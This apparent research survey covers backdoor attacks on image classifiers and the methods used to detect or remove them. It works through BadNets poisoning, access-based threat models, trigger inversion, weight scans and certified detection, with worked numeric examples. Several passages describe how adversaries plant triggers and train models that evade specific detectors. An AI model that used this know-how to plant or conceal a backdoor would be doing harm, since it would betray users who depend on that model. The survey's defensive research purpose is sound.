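# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers: how detectability depends on what the adversary controls

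## What a backdoor is and what its planter may control

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour that makes the classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the adversary whenever an image carries a secret pattern. The pattern is the trigger, and the chosen answer is the target class. A classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose answers depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with the labels on many example images. Anyone who can tamper with the examples, the training procedure or the resulting weights may be able to plant a backdoor.

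The usual example is a road-sign classifier that recognises stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. It is as accurate as a clean classifier on signs without the sticker, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

### Notation and the two aims

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses the following notation, slightly simplified here. Let f be the classifier and C the clean set of pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label. The adversary chooses a target class t and a trigger function T, which turns an image x into its triggered version T(x). For a simple patch, T overwrites the pixels in one small region with a fixed pattern and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Other trigger functions blend a faint second picture into the whole image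 or warp the image slightly, and some produce a different pattern for every image.

The poisoned set P consists of triggered images, usually with the false label t. Researchers call an attack that uses false labels a dirty-label attack, and one in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels a clean-label attack. Training minimises the same loss, or measure of error, that an honest trainer would use, summed over C and P. The network learns the real task from C and the association between trigger and target class from P.

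The adversary has two aims, and each has its own measure:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of test images from classes other than t for which f(T(x)) = t. The adversary wants this high.
- **Clean accuracy:** the share of untouched test images for which f(x) = y. The adversary wants this to stay where an honest model would have it.

Excluding the target class from the first measure matters because an accurate model assigns that class's images to it even without a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that averages over all test images. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% on that formula.

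The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the adversary has altered, |P| / (|P| + |C|). *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones, which gives a slightly larger figure for the same attack.

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the adversary alters 2,500 training images, for instance by putting a small white square in one corner and changing the label to "airplane". *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports a clean accuracy of 93.65% for a common network, PreAct-ResNet18, trained on the unaltered images. For the same network after 5% poisoning with a patch trigger, *Enhancing Fine-Tuning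 Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 92.35% and an attack success rate of 89.52%. The backdoored model therefore misclassifies 765 of the 10,000 clean test images, compared with 635 for the clean model, and assigns roughly 8,060 of the 9,000 triggered images from other classes to the target class. The two papers trained their models separately, so part of the difference in clean accuracy may be unrelated to the backdoor. An owner without a clean model for comparison would have little reason to be suspicious.

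*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still evaluates its defence by clean accuracy and attack success rate, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic sign images with a default poisoning rate of 10%.

### BadNets

This line of research began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which showed that a party who trains a network for a customer can return one that performs well on the customer's test images but misbehaves on inputs the trainer chooses. The 2019 journal version, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, contains the full experiments.

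Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They used the single pixel to run all 90 attacks that make one digit come out as another. The backdoored networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67% on clean digits, against 0.5% for the honestly trained network, and failed to give the adversary's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. A harder variant, which moved every digit up by one when the pattern appeared, still worked on more than 99% of triggered images. They varied the share of backdoored images between 10% and 50% and found that 10% was enough. Larger shares strengthened the backdoor slightly and somewhat reduced accuracy on clean digits.

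The second case was a detector for American traffic signs, which the researchers trained on a dataset of 8,612 images. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
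| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the clean accuracies as comparable, which is fair for the square and flower networks. The bomb network lost almost three points on average, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a careful customer might have rejected it. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

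They then asked whether a backdoor survives when a user adapts a downloaded network to a new task. They kept the early layers of a backdoored American network and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one adapted from a network without a backdoor, but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. Retraining on clean data had weakened the backdoor considerably but not erased it. They also traced the backdoor to three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the American network. These neurons became active only when the trigger was present, and they responded to it in the Swedish network too.

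An attack may use much less access than its threat model allows, which makes some attacks hard to classify by access. The BadNets threat model lets the adversary change the training procedure at will and even set the weights by hand. But in the experiments, the researchers planted backdoors mainly by adding poisoned images, and on MNIST they sometimes also had to adjust training settings such as the step size. Wu and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues both class BadNets as a data-poisoning attack.

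### Three grades of access

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, controlling the training process, and modifying the weights directly. Each corresponds to an ordinary way of obtaining a classifier and leaves the defender with different things to examine.

| What the adversary does | Realistic case | What the defender holds |
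|---|---|---|
| Alters some of the training data | A company trains its own model on images scraped from the web, and an adversary has planted some of them | The full training set, control of the training run, and the finished model |
| Runs the training | A company pays an outside provider to train its model | The finished model, some clean test images, and perhaps the data that the company supplied, but no assurance about the data that the provider used |
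| Edits the weights directly | A developer downloads a pre-trained model that an adversary has altered | The model file, some clean test images, and perhaps a public dataset that the uploader names as the training data |

The weakest adversary in the table is the black-box poisoner, who alters part of the training data but neither sees nor controls the victim's model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an adversary, such as an insider on a data-collection team, who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add a few images. In a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, around 50 poisoned ones gave an attack success rate above 90%. That is a poisoning rate below 0.01%, far under the 0.1% to 10% that Wu and colleagues cover in their benchmark. In an intermediate case, Guo and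 colleagues allow a poisoner to know the network's architecture and training settings but not to change them.

Full access means control of the training data and the model, whether the adversary runs the training, edits the weights, or does both. The adversary can choose the loss function, and so can train the network to hide the backdoor as well as to have one. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that edits the weights directly, altering one neuron in every layer except the last, without retraining or any training images. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack that flips a single bit of the weights in a computer's memory while the model is running. Inspecting the stored model file beforehand would not reveal this backdoor, because it does not exist until the bit is flipped.

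Full access is a realistic assumption because few users train from scratch. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. In 2019 IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, launched TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection. The programme concentrated on finished models because, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), organisations often acquire a model with little or no view of the data and procedure used to train it.

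The table pairs weak adversaries with well-informed defenders, but a weak adversary can also face a defender with little information. Suppose the company in the first row trains on poisoned web images, notices nothing, and publishes its model. Everyone who downloads it faces a backdoor from a black-box poisoner but has only the finished model to inspect. If poisoning attacks turn out to be easier to find, the reason could be that the adversary was weaker or that the defender could inspect the training set. Separating these explanations requires a comparison that gives defenders the same material against weak and strong adversaries.

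### Two meanings of "black-box"

Chen and colleagues use "black-box" for an adversary who cannot see the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use it for a defender who can submit images and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. Their white-box defender has the complete description of the network, including its weights. They warn in a footnote that these terms describe the detector's power, not the malicious trainer's.

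The two meanings are independent. An adversary with full access may face a black-box defender, such as a customer who reaches the model only through a web service, or a white-box defender who has downloaded every weight. A black-box poisoner may also face either kind. Usage varies too. Reese and colleagues use "white-box access" for an attacker who can alter the training set, which is nearly the opposite of how Chen and colleagues describe the same situation. A claim that an attack "works in the black-box setting" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose access is restricted.

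### How to score a detector

A detector for backdoored models typically gives each model a suspicion score and flags those that score above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags.

Suppose a detector examines four backdoored models and four clean ones, and gives these scores:

| | Scores |
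|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Clean models | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models (a true positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flags one of the four clean models (a false positive rate of 25%). Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm and still catches the same three backdoored models. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four but keeps the false alarm.

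The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in 15 of the 16 such pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

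A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when backdoors are rare. In a repository of 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag nine backdoored models and about 50 clean ones. The same arithmetic applies to dataset screening, the search for poisoned images in a training set. At those rates, screening the poisoned CIFAR-10 set would remove 2,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images and 2,375 clean ones, leaving 250 poisoned images in the set.

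Some false alarms also point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models often learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an adversary could exploit some of these much like a planted trigger.

### Finding a backdoor and removing one

Detection means deciding whether a model, an image or a dataset is compromised. Removal, also called mitigation, means changing the model so that the trigger stops working while accuracy on clean images holds up, typically by deleting suspicious neurons or training further on clean images. A defender can attempt removal without detecting anything first, by treating every incoming model as suspect. Goldwasser and colleagues study backdoors that no efficient test can find, and they discuss neutralising them without detection, for example by adding random noise to each input. That defence depends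 on knowing roughly how much the adversary needs to change the image.

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports results for nine defences against the 5% patch attack on the CIFAR-10 model, each using a small set of clean images. Eight cut the attack success rate from 89.52% to below 3%. One of those eight brought it to zero but reduced clean accuracy to 81.58%. The ninth only lowered the success rate to 88.33%. The defence effectiveness rate combines both changes in one score. It is the drop in attack success rate minus any drop in clean accuracy, plus one, all divided by two. A defence that ended at 92.27% accuracy and 2.12% attack success scores 93.66%, the one that reduced accuracy to 81.58% scores 89.38%, and leaving the model unchanged scores 50%.

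A patch on CIFAR-10 is an easy case for the defender. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images. They also measured whether a triggered image gets its correct label back, since a cleaned model may stop giving the attacker's target label and still misclassify the image. Reese and colleagues list complete removal as an unsolved problem, because the methods in their programme reduced the threat but a defender could not be certain that nothing remained. Removing a backdoor therefore doesn't show that a detector would have found it, and a backdoor that escapes detection may still be removable.

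### The question and three answers

Views differ on whether a backdoor is easier to find when its planter had full access to the model or when the planter could only slip poisoned images into someone else's training set. One view is that full access makes detection easier, because shaping the model directly leaves a larger anomaly for methods such as trigger inversion (a search for a pattern that pushes images into one class) and parameter scans (a search for outlying weights or neurons) to find. Another is that full access makes detection harder, because an adversary who controls the training or the weights can look for the same anomalies and remove them, perhaps so thoroughly that no efficient test could tell the backdoored model from a clean one. A third is that access matters little, because detectors rely on assumptions about the trigger, such as that it is small or the same in every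 image, and they succeed when the trigger fits those assumptions and fail when it does not, regardless of who planted the backdoor or how.

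## How inspectors search a trained model for a trigger

To inspect a model for a trigger, an inspector needs the finished classifier and, for most methods, a small set of clean images. The inspector doesn't need the training set or any record of the training run, and so can apply the same test to a model that a black-box poisoner corrupted and to one that a dishonest supplier built. Each method tests for a particular irregularity that backdoors tend to leave in a model, so it misses backdoors that don't leave that irregularity.

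### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach that most later trigger inversion builds on. Making a clean classifier label every image "cat" takes a large change to each image, because trucks, ships and dogs must all be moved into the cat class. If the model has a backdoor with "cat" as its target class, stamping the trigger on each image is enough. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that moves images from all other classes into class t. For the target class, δ(t) can't exceed the size of the trigger, so if the trigger is small, δ(t) should be far smaller for that class than for any other.

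The method measures δ for every class and looks for an outlier:

1. Treat one class, t, as a possible target. Define a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ of colours. Together they turn an image x into x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was.
2. Adjust m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| over the clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which falls as more of the altered images come out as t. The second is a penalty on the mask's size |m|, the sum of its entries. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class t.
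3. Repeat the search for every class, which gives one mask size per class.
4. Find the median mask size and each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. The method flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

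Suppose the search on a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 14, 88, 91, 95, 97, 99, 100, 102, 105 and 110. The median is 98. The distances from it are 84, 10, 7, 3, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12, with a median of 5.5, so the scaled deviation is 8.15. The smallest mask has an index of 84 / 8.15 = 10.3, and the method flags its class. Using the mean and standard deviation would have given an index of only about 2.8, because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation. The cut-off in this example is a mask size of about 82. If the smallest mask had been 84, the median and the scaled deviation would be the same, its index would be 1.7, and the model would pass.

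Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They created four by BadNets-style poisoning, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, TrojanNN, which picks out influential neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that excites them, and retrains part of the network. All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The search was less precise at identifying the target class. In a model that distinguishes 1,283 faces, it flagged the true target and 23 other classes. Checking that model took 5.2 hours, at about 15 seconds per class. A faster version, which dropped unpromising classes early, took 1.3 hours.

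In the four poisoned models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the real trigger and was usually slightly smaller (12 pixels instead of 16 for the handwritten digits). In the two TrojanNN models, it appeared in a different place and was much smaller than the real trigger, with a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481 in one model and 574 instead of 3,598 in the other. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute this to the retuning of chosen neurons, which many patterns besides the intended trigger can then activate. So in these two cases, tampering directly with the model allowed a smaller pattern than the adversary's own trigger to produce the target class.

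Neural Cleanse did worse in later tests on larger samples. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) compared its own detector with Neural Cleanse, using 20 backdoored models for each combination of trigger and dataset. Neural Cleanse caught 50% of the models with a square trigger on German traffic signs, 80% on house numbers and 35% on CIFAR-10. It also flagged 20%, 40% and 20% of the clean models, respectively. Some false alarms are expected with a fixed threshold of 2. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two deviations below the centre, and the chance that at least one of ten independent classes did so would be about 21%.

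### Larger, fainter and more selective triggers

Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is small, looks the same in every image, works on images from every class, and leads to one of only a few target classes. When Wang, Yao and colleagues tested larger square triggers on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, the target class's mask became indistinguishable from the others once the trigger exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for faces, which had 1,283 classes. With more classes, each clean class is harder to reach from all the others, so clean masks are larger and the mask for a big trigger is still small by comparison.

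Adding more target classes also defeats the outlier test, because small masks are then no longer rare. The index became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets. The searches still recovered the triggers, and a person who looked at the recovered patterns could have noticed them.

A trigger that works only on images from one source class, such as stop signs, is also hard to find, because no small mask moves images from all the other classes into the target class. Inspectors can search each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes 90 searches instead of ten for a model with ten classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues found one such backdoor in a digit classifier this way.

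Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by summing the values in its mask, so a faint trigger can count as larger than a conspicuous one. If an adversary blends a pattern into the whole of a 32-by-32 image at 10% strength, the mask has the value 0.1 at each of 1,024 pixels, giving a size of about 102. An opaque four-by-four patch has a size of 16, less than a sixth as large, even though a person is more likely to notice it.

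Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, search for a trigger without using a mask. For each source class s and target class t, they look for the smallest perturbation v that, when added to the images of class s, moves at least a chosen share π of them (for example, 80%) into t. The search starts from v = 0 and takes gradient steps until it reaches that share. The size of v is measured by a norm such as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A faint pattern spread across the whole image can have a smaller L2 norm than a small, strong patch. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives a norm of 0.55, while changing a four-by-four patch by 0.5 in each colour gives 3.5.

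They also replaced the fixed threshold with a significance test that allows for the number of comparisons. With K classes there are K(K − 1) pairs. The test takes the reciprocal of each perturbation size, so that a suspiciously small perturbation becomes a large number. It then estimates the distribution G that these numbers follow in pairs without a backdoor. For this it uses only the (K − 1)² smallest values, which should come from clean pairs if the model has at most one target class. The p-value for the largest reciprocal, r, is

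p = 1 − G(r)^(K(K−1)).

Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so a value that only one clean pair in a thousand would exceed gives p = 1 − 0.999^90, or 8.6%, which is too high to raise an alarm at the usual 5% level. A further correction deals with classes that the model already confuses, since a small perturbation may make it classify many cats as dogs without any backdoor. The method is for triggers that people can't see. A visible object, such as a pair of glasses on a face, may require a large perturbation, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis leave such triggers to a separate detector.

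GRASP, a study from the TrojAI programme described by Reese and colleagues, offers an explanation for why gradient descent can find a backdoor among so many possible patterns. A backdoored model's output often changes little when the trigger is altered slightly. Many approximate versions of the trigger therefore work too, and the search only has to find one of them. By the same reasoning, a trigger that worked only in its exact form would be much harder to recover.

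### Searching in feature space

Warping triggers break a more basic assumption than the one about size, namely that a fixed mask and pattern can reproduce the trigger. The WaNet attack warps each image slightly, so which pixels change, and by how much, depends on the image. Instagram-style photo filters raise the same difficulty because they recolour each pixel based on its existing colour. A pixel-space search on a model with either kind of trigger may find some pattern that leads to the target class, but there is no reason to expect that pattern to be unusually small.

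Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for regularity in the network's internal activity instead. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into neuron activations, called features, and the second part turns the features into a label. In CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, they found that most triggered images produced similar values on a small set of neurons, whatever the images showed. They argue that this has to happen in a successful attack, because the trigger must produce the target label regardless of the rest of the image.

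In geometric terms, the features of triggered images lie close to a hyperplane, H = {a : m⊙a = m⊙t}. Here m is a mask over neurons instead of pixels, t is a fixed list of activations, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. FeatureRE trains a small image-to-image network, F, to act as the trigger, and searches for m at the same time. For a candidate target class y, it minimises

ℓ(B((1 − m)⊙a + m⊙t), y), where t is the average of m⊙A(F(x)) over the clean images.

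FeatureRE takes the features of a clean image, overwrites the selected neurons with the values that F's images typically produce, and checks whether the label becomes y. To keep the search from finding something meaningless, F must leave images looking similar to the originals, the selected neurons must take nearly the same values for all of F's images, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the overwriting works on more than 80% of images. Because this threshold is fixed and doesn't depend on comparing classes, having many target classes doesn't hide a backdoor. In a test on 20 models, half of which had a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one, FeatureRE classified 18 correctly.

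Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with earlier inversion methods on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each trigger type and ten clean images per class:

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 83% | 60% | 50% | 93% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 78% | 73% | 73% | 93% |
| Different pattern for each image | 58% | 55% | 55% | 95% |

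The figures are the share of all 40 models that each method classified correctly. Twenty of the models have backdoors, so a method that called every model clean would get 50%. K-arm did this when the triggers were photo filters, though it detected every backdoor that used a patch. All four methods do well on patches, but their results differ when the trigger is not a fixed set of pixels.

The researchers also attacked their own method by training backdoored models with an extra loss term that discourages separation between trigger features and ordinary ones. A black-box poisoner can't do this, because it requires control over the training loss. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.34% to 87.36%, and attack success rate dropped from 99.98% to 93.67%. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well reject a model that fell seven points below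 it. Still, the researchers made only one such attempt, and a determined adversary might find a way to evade detection with smaller losses.

The same group generalised the idea in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which searches for the space in which the trigger is simple as well as for the trigger itself. A triggered image takes the form

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)⊙φ(x) + m⊙t),

where φ translates an image into another representation and φ⁻¹ translates it back. If φ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. For a filter or a warp, the hope is to find a φ under which the trigger becomes a fixed pattern in a small part of the representation. Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse. The mask may cover about 10% of the new space, and the result has to remain visually similar to the original image. As in FeatureRE, the trigger's internal features also have to produce the target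 label when the search combines them with features from other clean images.

On a CIFAR-10 model with a patch trigger, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered sent 92.40% of test images to the target class. For other triggers, its success rate was between 64% and 74% for three photo filters, 61.90% for the warp, and 55.83% for an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in the image. UNICORN's recovered triggers achieved at least 94.57% in every case. All these models were known to have backdoors, so these figures are not detection rates. A search flexible enough to imitate any trigger may also find transformations that fool a clean model. UNICORN relies on its constraint on internal features to tie the recovered trigger to the backdoor. Without this constraint, its average success rate on another network fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

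A third method, BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion by decoupling benign features), starts from the clean features. *BAN* (2024) gives its first step as a search for a feature mask m that minimises

ℓ(B(a⊙m), y) − ℓ(B(a⊙(1 − m)), y),

where y is now the image's correct label. The features that m keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the features it leaves out should be useless for that purpose. BTI-DBF then looks for a trigger that disturbs the left-out features while preserving the others. According to *BAN*, nothing in this formula limits the size of m. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to fill the mask with ones, which leaves no features in the second group for the trigger search to work with. *BAN* proposes a modified version that constrains the mask.

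*REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but for a pattern blended into the whole image it produced something very different from the real trigger. *REFINE* uses this result to support a defence that does not rely on inversion, and it focuses on cleaning triggered images. Cleaning by inversion requires a more faithful copy of the trigger than detection does, so a poor copy could still be enough to detect a backdoor. The result does show, however, that a search guided by internal features can have difficulty with diffuse triggers.

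### Scanning the weights

Trigger inversion needs clean images and substantial computation. A parameter scan needs only the model file and doesn't run the model.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines only the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies an image's features by each row to get a score for that class. Training on an image pushes its class's row in the direction of the image's features and pushes the other rows away. In most networks the features are never negative, so each row collects positive contributions from its own class and negative ones from all the others. With dirty-label poisoning, the target class's row also collects positive contributions from triggered images of dogs, trucks and ships, which still have many of their original classes' features. The average weight of the target row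 should therefore be unusually high.

The test computes the average weight of each row and then Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

If eight classes have average weights, in thousandths, of −6, −5, −5, −4, −4, −3, −2 and 6, then Q = 8/12 = 0.67. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the test would flag the last class as a likely target.

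Fields and colleagues tried this on more than 700 models, most of them from the TrojAI programme (502 clean and 174 backdoored, with several architectures and poisoning rates from 2% to 50%). When the triggers were small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. This result matches the figures in the paper's introduction, 98% detection with under 4% false positives.

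The paper reports inconsistent results for photo filters. The text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 9%, but the table of thresholds gives 16.3% at the same false positive rate, and 4.7% even when the test flags almost half of the clean models. If the table is correct, the scan works on filters, but considerably less well than on polygons.

The same study found that Q tends to rise with the poisoning rate, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters, so an adversary who poisons fewer images tends to leave a weaker signal. The scan also assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. If the trigger works on only one source class, the target row would collect extra features from that class alone. A clean-label attack, in which every poisoned image already belongs to the target class, should leave an even weaker signal. Both predictions follow from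 the derivation, but the study didn't test them.

TrojanNN, which retunes an already trained network, left a clear outlier in face- and speech-recognition models. The scan failed on an age-estimation model attacked with TrojanNN, because the target row's average started so low that it still wasn't an outlier after the attack raised it. An inspector with a clean copy of the model would have noticed the increase, but inspectors seldom have one.

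Fields and colleagues then trained backdoored traffic-sign models with a loss term that penalises a high average in the target row. This removed the outlier. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%, much smaller drops than those from evading FeatureRE. The researchers point out that the evasion created a cluster of slightly negative weights in the target row, which is easy to see on a plot. But an inspector has to know to look for the cluster, and an adversary who controls the loss could try to penalise it as well.

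The channel-Lipschitz test looks at the whole network instead of the final layer. A channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional layer, and its Lipschitz constant is a limit on how sharply that output can respond to a change in the input. For channel k with output F_k, it is the smallest number L_k for which

‖F_k(x) − F_k(x′)‖ ≤ L_k‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Putting the triggered image T(x) in place of x′ shows why this matters for backdoors. The trigger can change the channel's output by at most L_k times the size of the change it makes to the image. If a small trigger causes a large response in some channel, that channel must have a large constant. For a purely linear filter the constant depends only on the weights, so estimating it requires no images.

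*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) reports a strong correlation between a channel's Lipschitz constant and how much triggers change its output, and removes the channels with the highest constants. This is more useful for repairing a model than for judging whether it has a backdoor, since some channels in any clean network will also be more sensitive than the rest. The inequality also suggests that the test should be weakest against a filter or pattern that substantially alters the whole image, because ‖T(x) − x‖ is then large and channels with ordinary constants can produce a strong response.

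### Detection with a guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that it will catch a given kind of backdoor. Xiang, Xiong and Li designed the certified backdoor detector (CBD) to provide one, even when the adversary fully controls training. CBD assumes that a practical trigger should survive some noise, such as blur or sensor grain. If it does, the model assigns a sizeable region of images around each triggered image to the target class. If the trigger is also small, the original image lies close to that region, and adding random noise to the original will often produce an image inside it.

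CBD takes one correctly classified image from each of the K classes, makes many noisy copies of it (1,024 in the main experiments) by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and records how often the model assigns each label. It then averages these frequencies over the K images. The largest average is called the local dominant probability. Suppose a model has four classes, and noise never changes the label of the class-4 image but sends 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other three classes to class 4. The average for class 4 is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55. If noise changed no labels, every class would average 0.25.

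Clean models can also have high values. On the house-number dataset, which has ten classes, they averaged about 0.44. CBD therefore compares the inspected model with clean "shadow" models, which the inspector trains with the same architecture on a small clean dataset. The inspector computes the statistic for each model and flags the inspected one if its value is high enough relative to the shadow models' values, at a chosen significance level such as 5%.

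The guarantee has a compact form. Let S be the cut-off from the shadow models, Δ the largest L2 change that the trigger makes to the K images, and ρ the trigger's robustness, the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still go to the target class. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. CBD is certain to catch the backdoor if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − Φ⁻¹(S)).

Xiang, Xiong and Li used σ = 1.14 for CIFAR-10. With that value and invented values of ρ = 0.9 and S = 0.5, the guarantee covers every trigger with Δ below 1.46. If ρ were only 0.5, it would cover no triggers. The condition depends on the trigger's size and robustness and on the cut-off from the shadow models, not on how the adversary planted the backdoor.

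An inspector can't check the condition directly, because Δ and ρ describe a trigger the inspector hasn't seen. A passing result still rules out any backdoor whose trigger is small enough and robust enough, provided the model has only one trigger and one target class. Such triggers may have to be very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white in all three colours is already a change of 1.73.

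For random patterns with an L2 norm of at most 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of backdoored models on traffic signs, 84% on house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. More familiar triggers gave the following results, with the share caught first and the share covered by the guarantee in brackets:

| Models | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
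| Faint chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The ordinary BadNets patch is the easiest trigger for most inversion methods to find, but it gets the weakest guarantee because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. The false alarms on CIFAR-10 are also serious. These results come from a setting that discards the highest 20% of the shadow models' values as outliers, which lowers the cut-off. In the limit of many shadow models, this raises the theoretical bound on the false positive rate from 5% to 5% + 0.95 × 20% = 24%. With no values discarded, CBD flagged no clean models in this comparison but caught only half of the CIFAR-10 models with a square patch.

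CBD neither detected nor certified the WaNet warp, a subtle trigger that noise easily disrupts. Xiang, Xiong and Li used this fragility for another defence. They classified many noisy copies of each incoming image and took the majority label, and WaNet's attack success rate fell quickly while clean accuracy barely changed. They also suggest that certified detection, combined with training methods that provably keep a model from learning a backdoor, may one day cover all attacks, because each would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. Their theorem doesn't establish this. These training methods also require control of the training, so they can't help a customer who receives a finished model.

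### Detection from queries alone

CBD needs only labels from the model it inspects, but the inspector also needs clean images and the model's architecture to train the shadow models. A customer who uses a classifier through a web service may have neither, and can't compute the gradients that trigger inversion uses.

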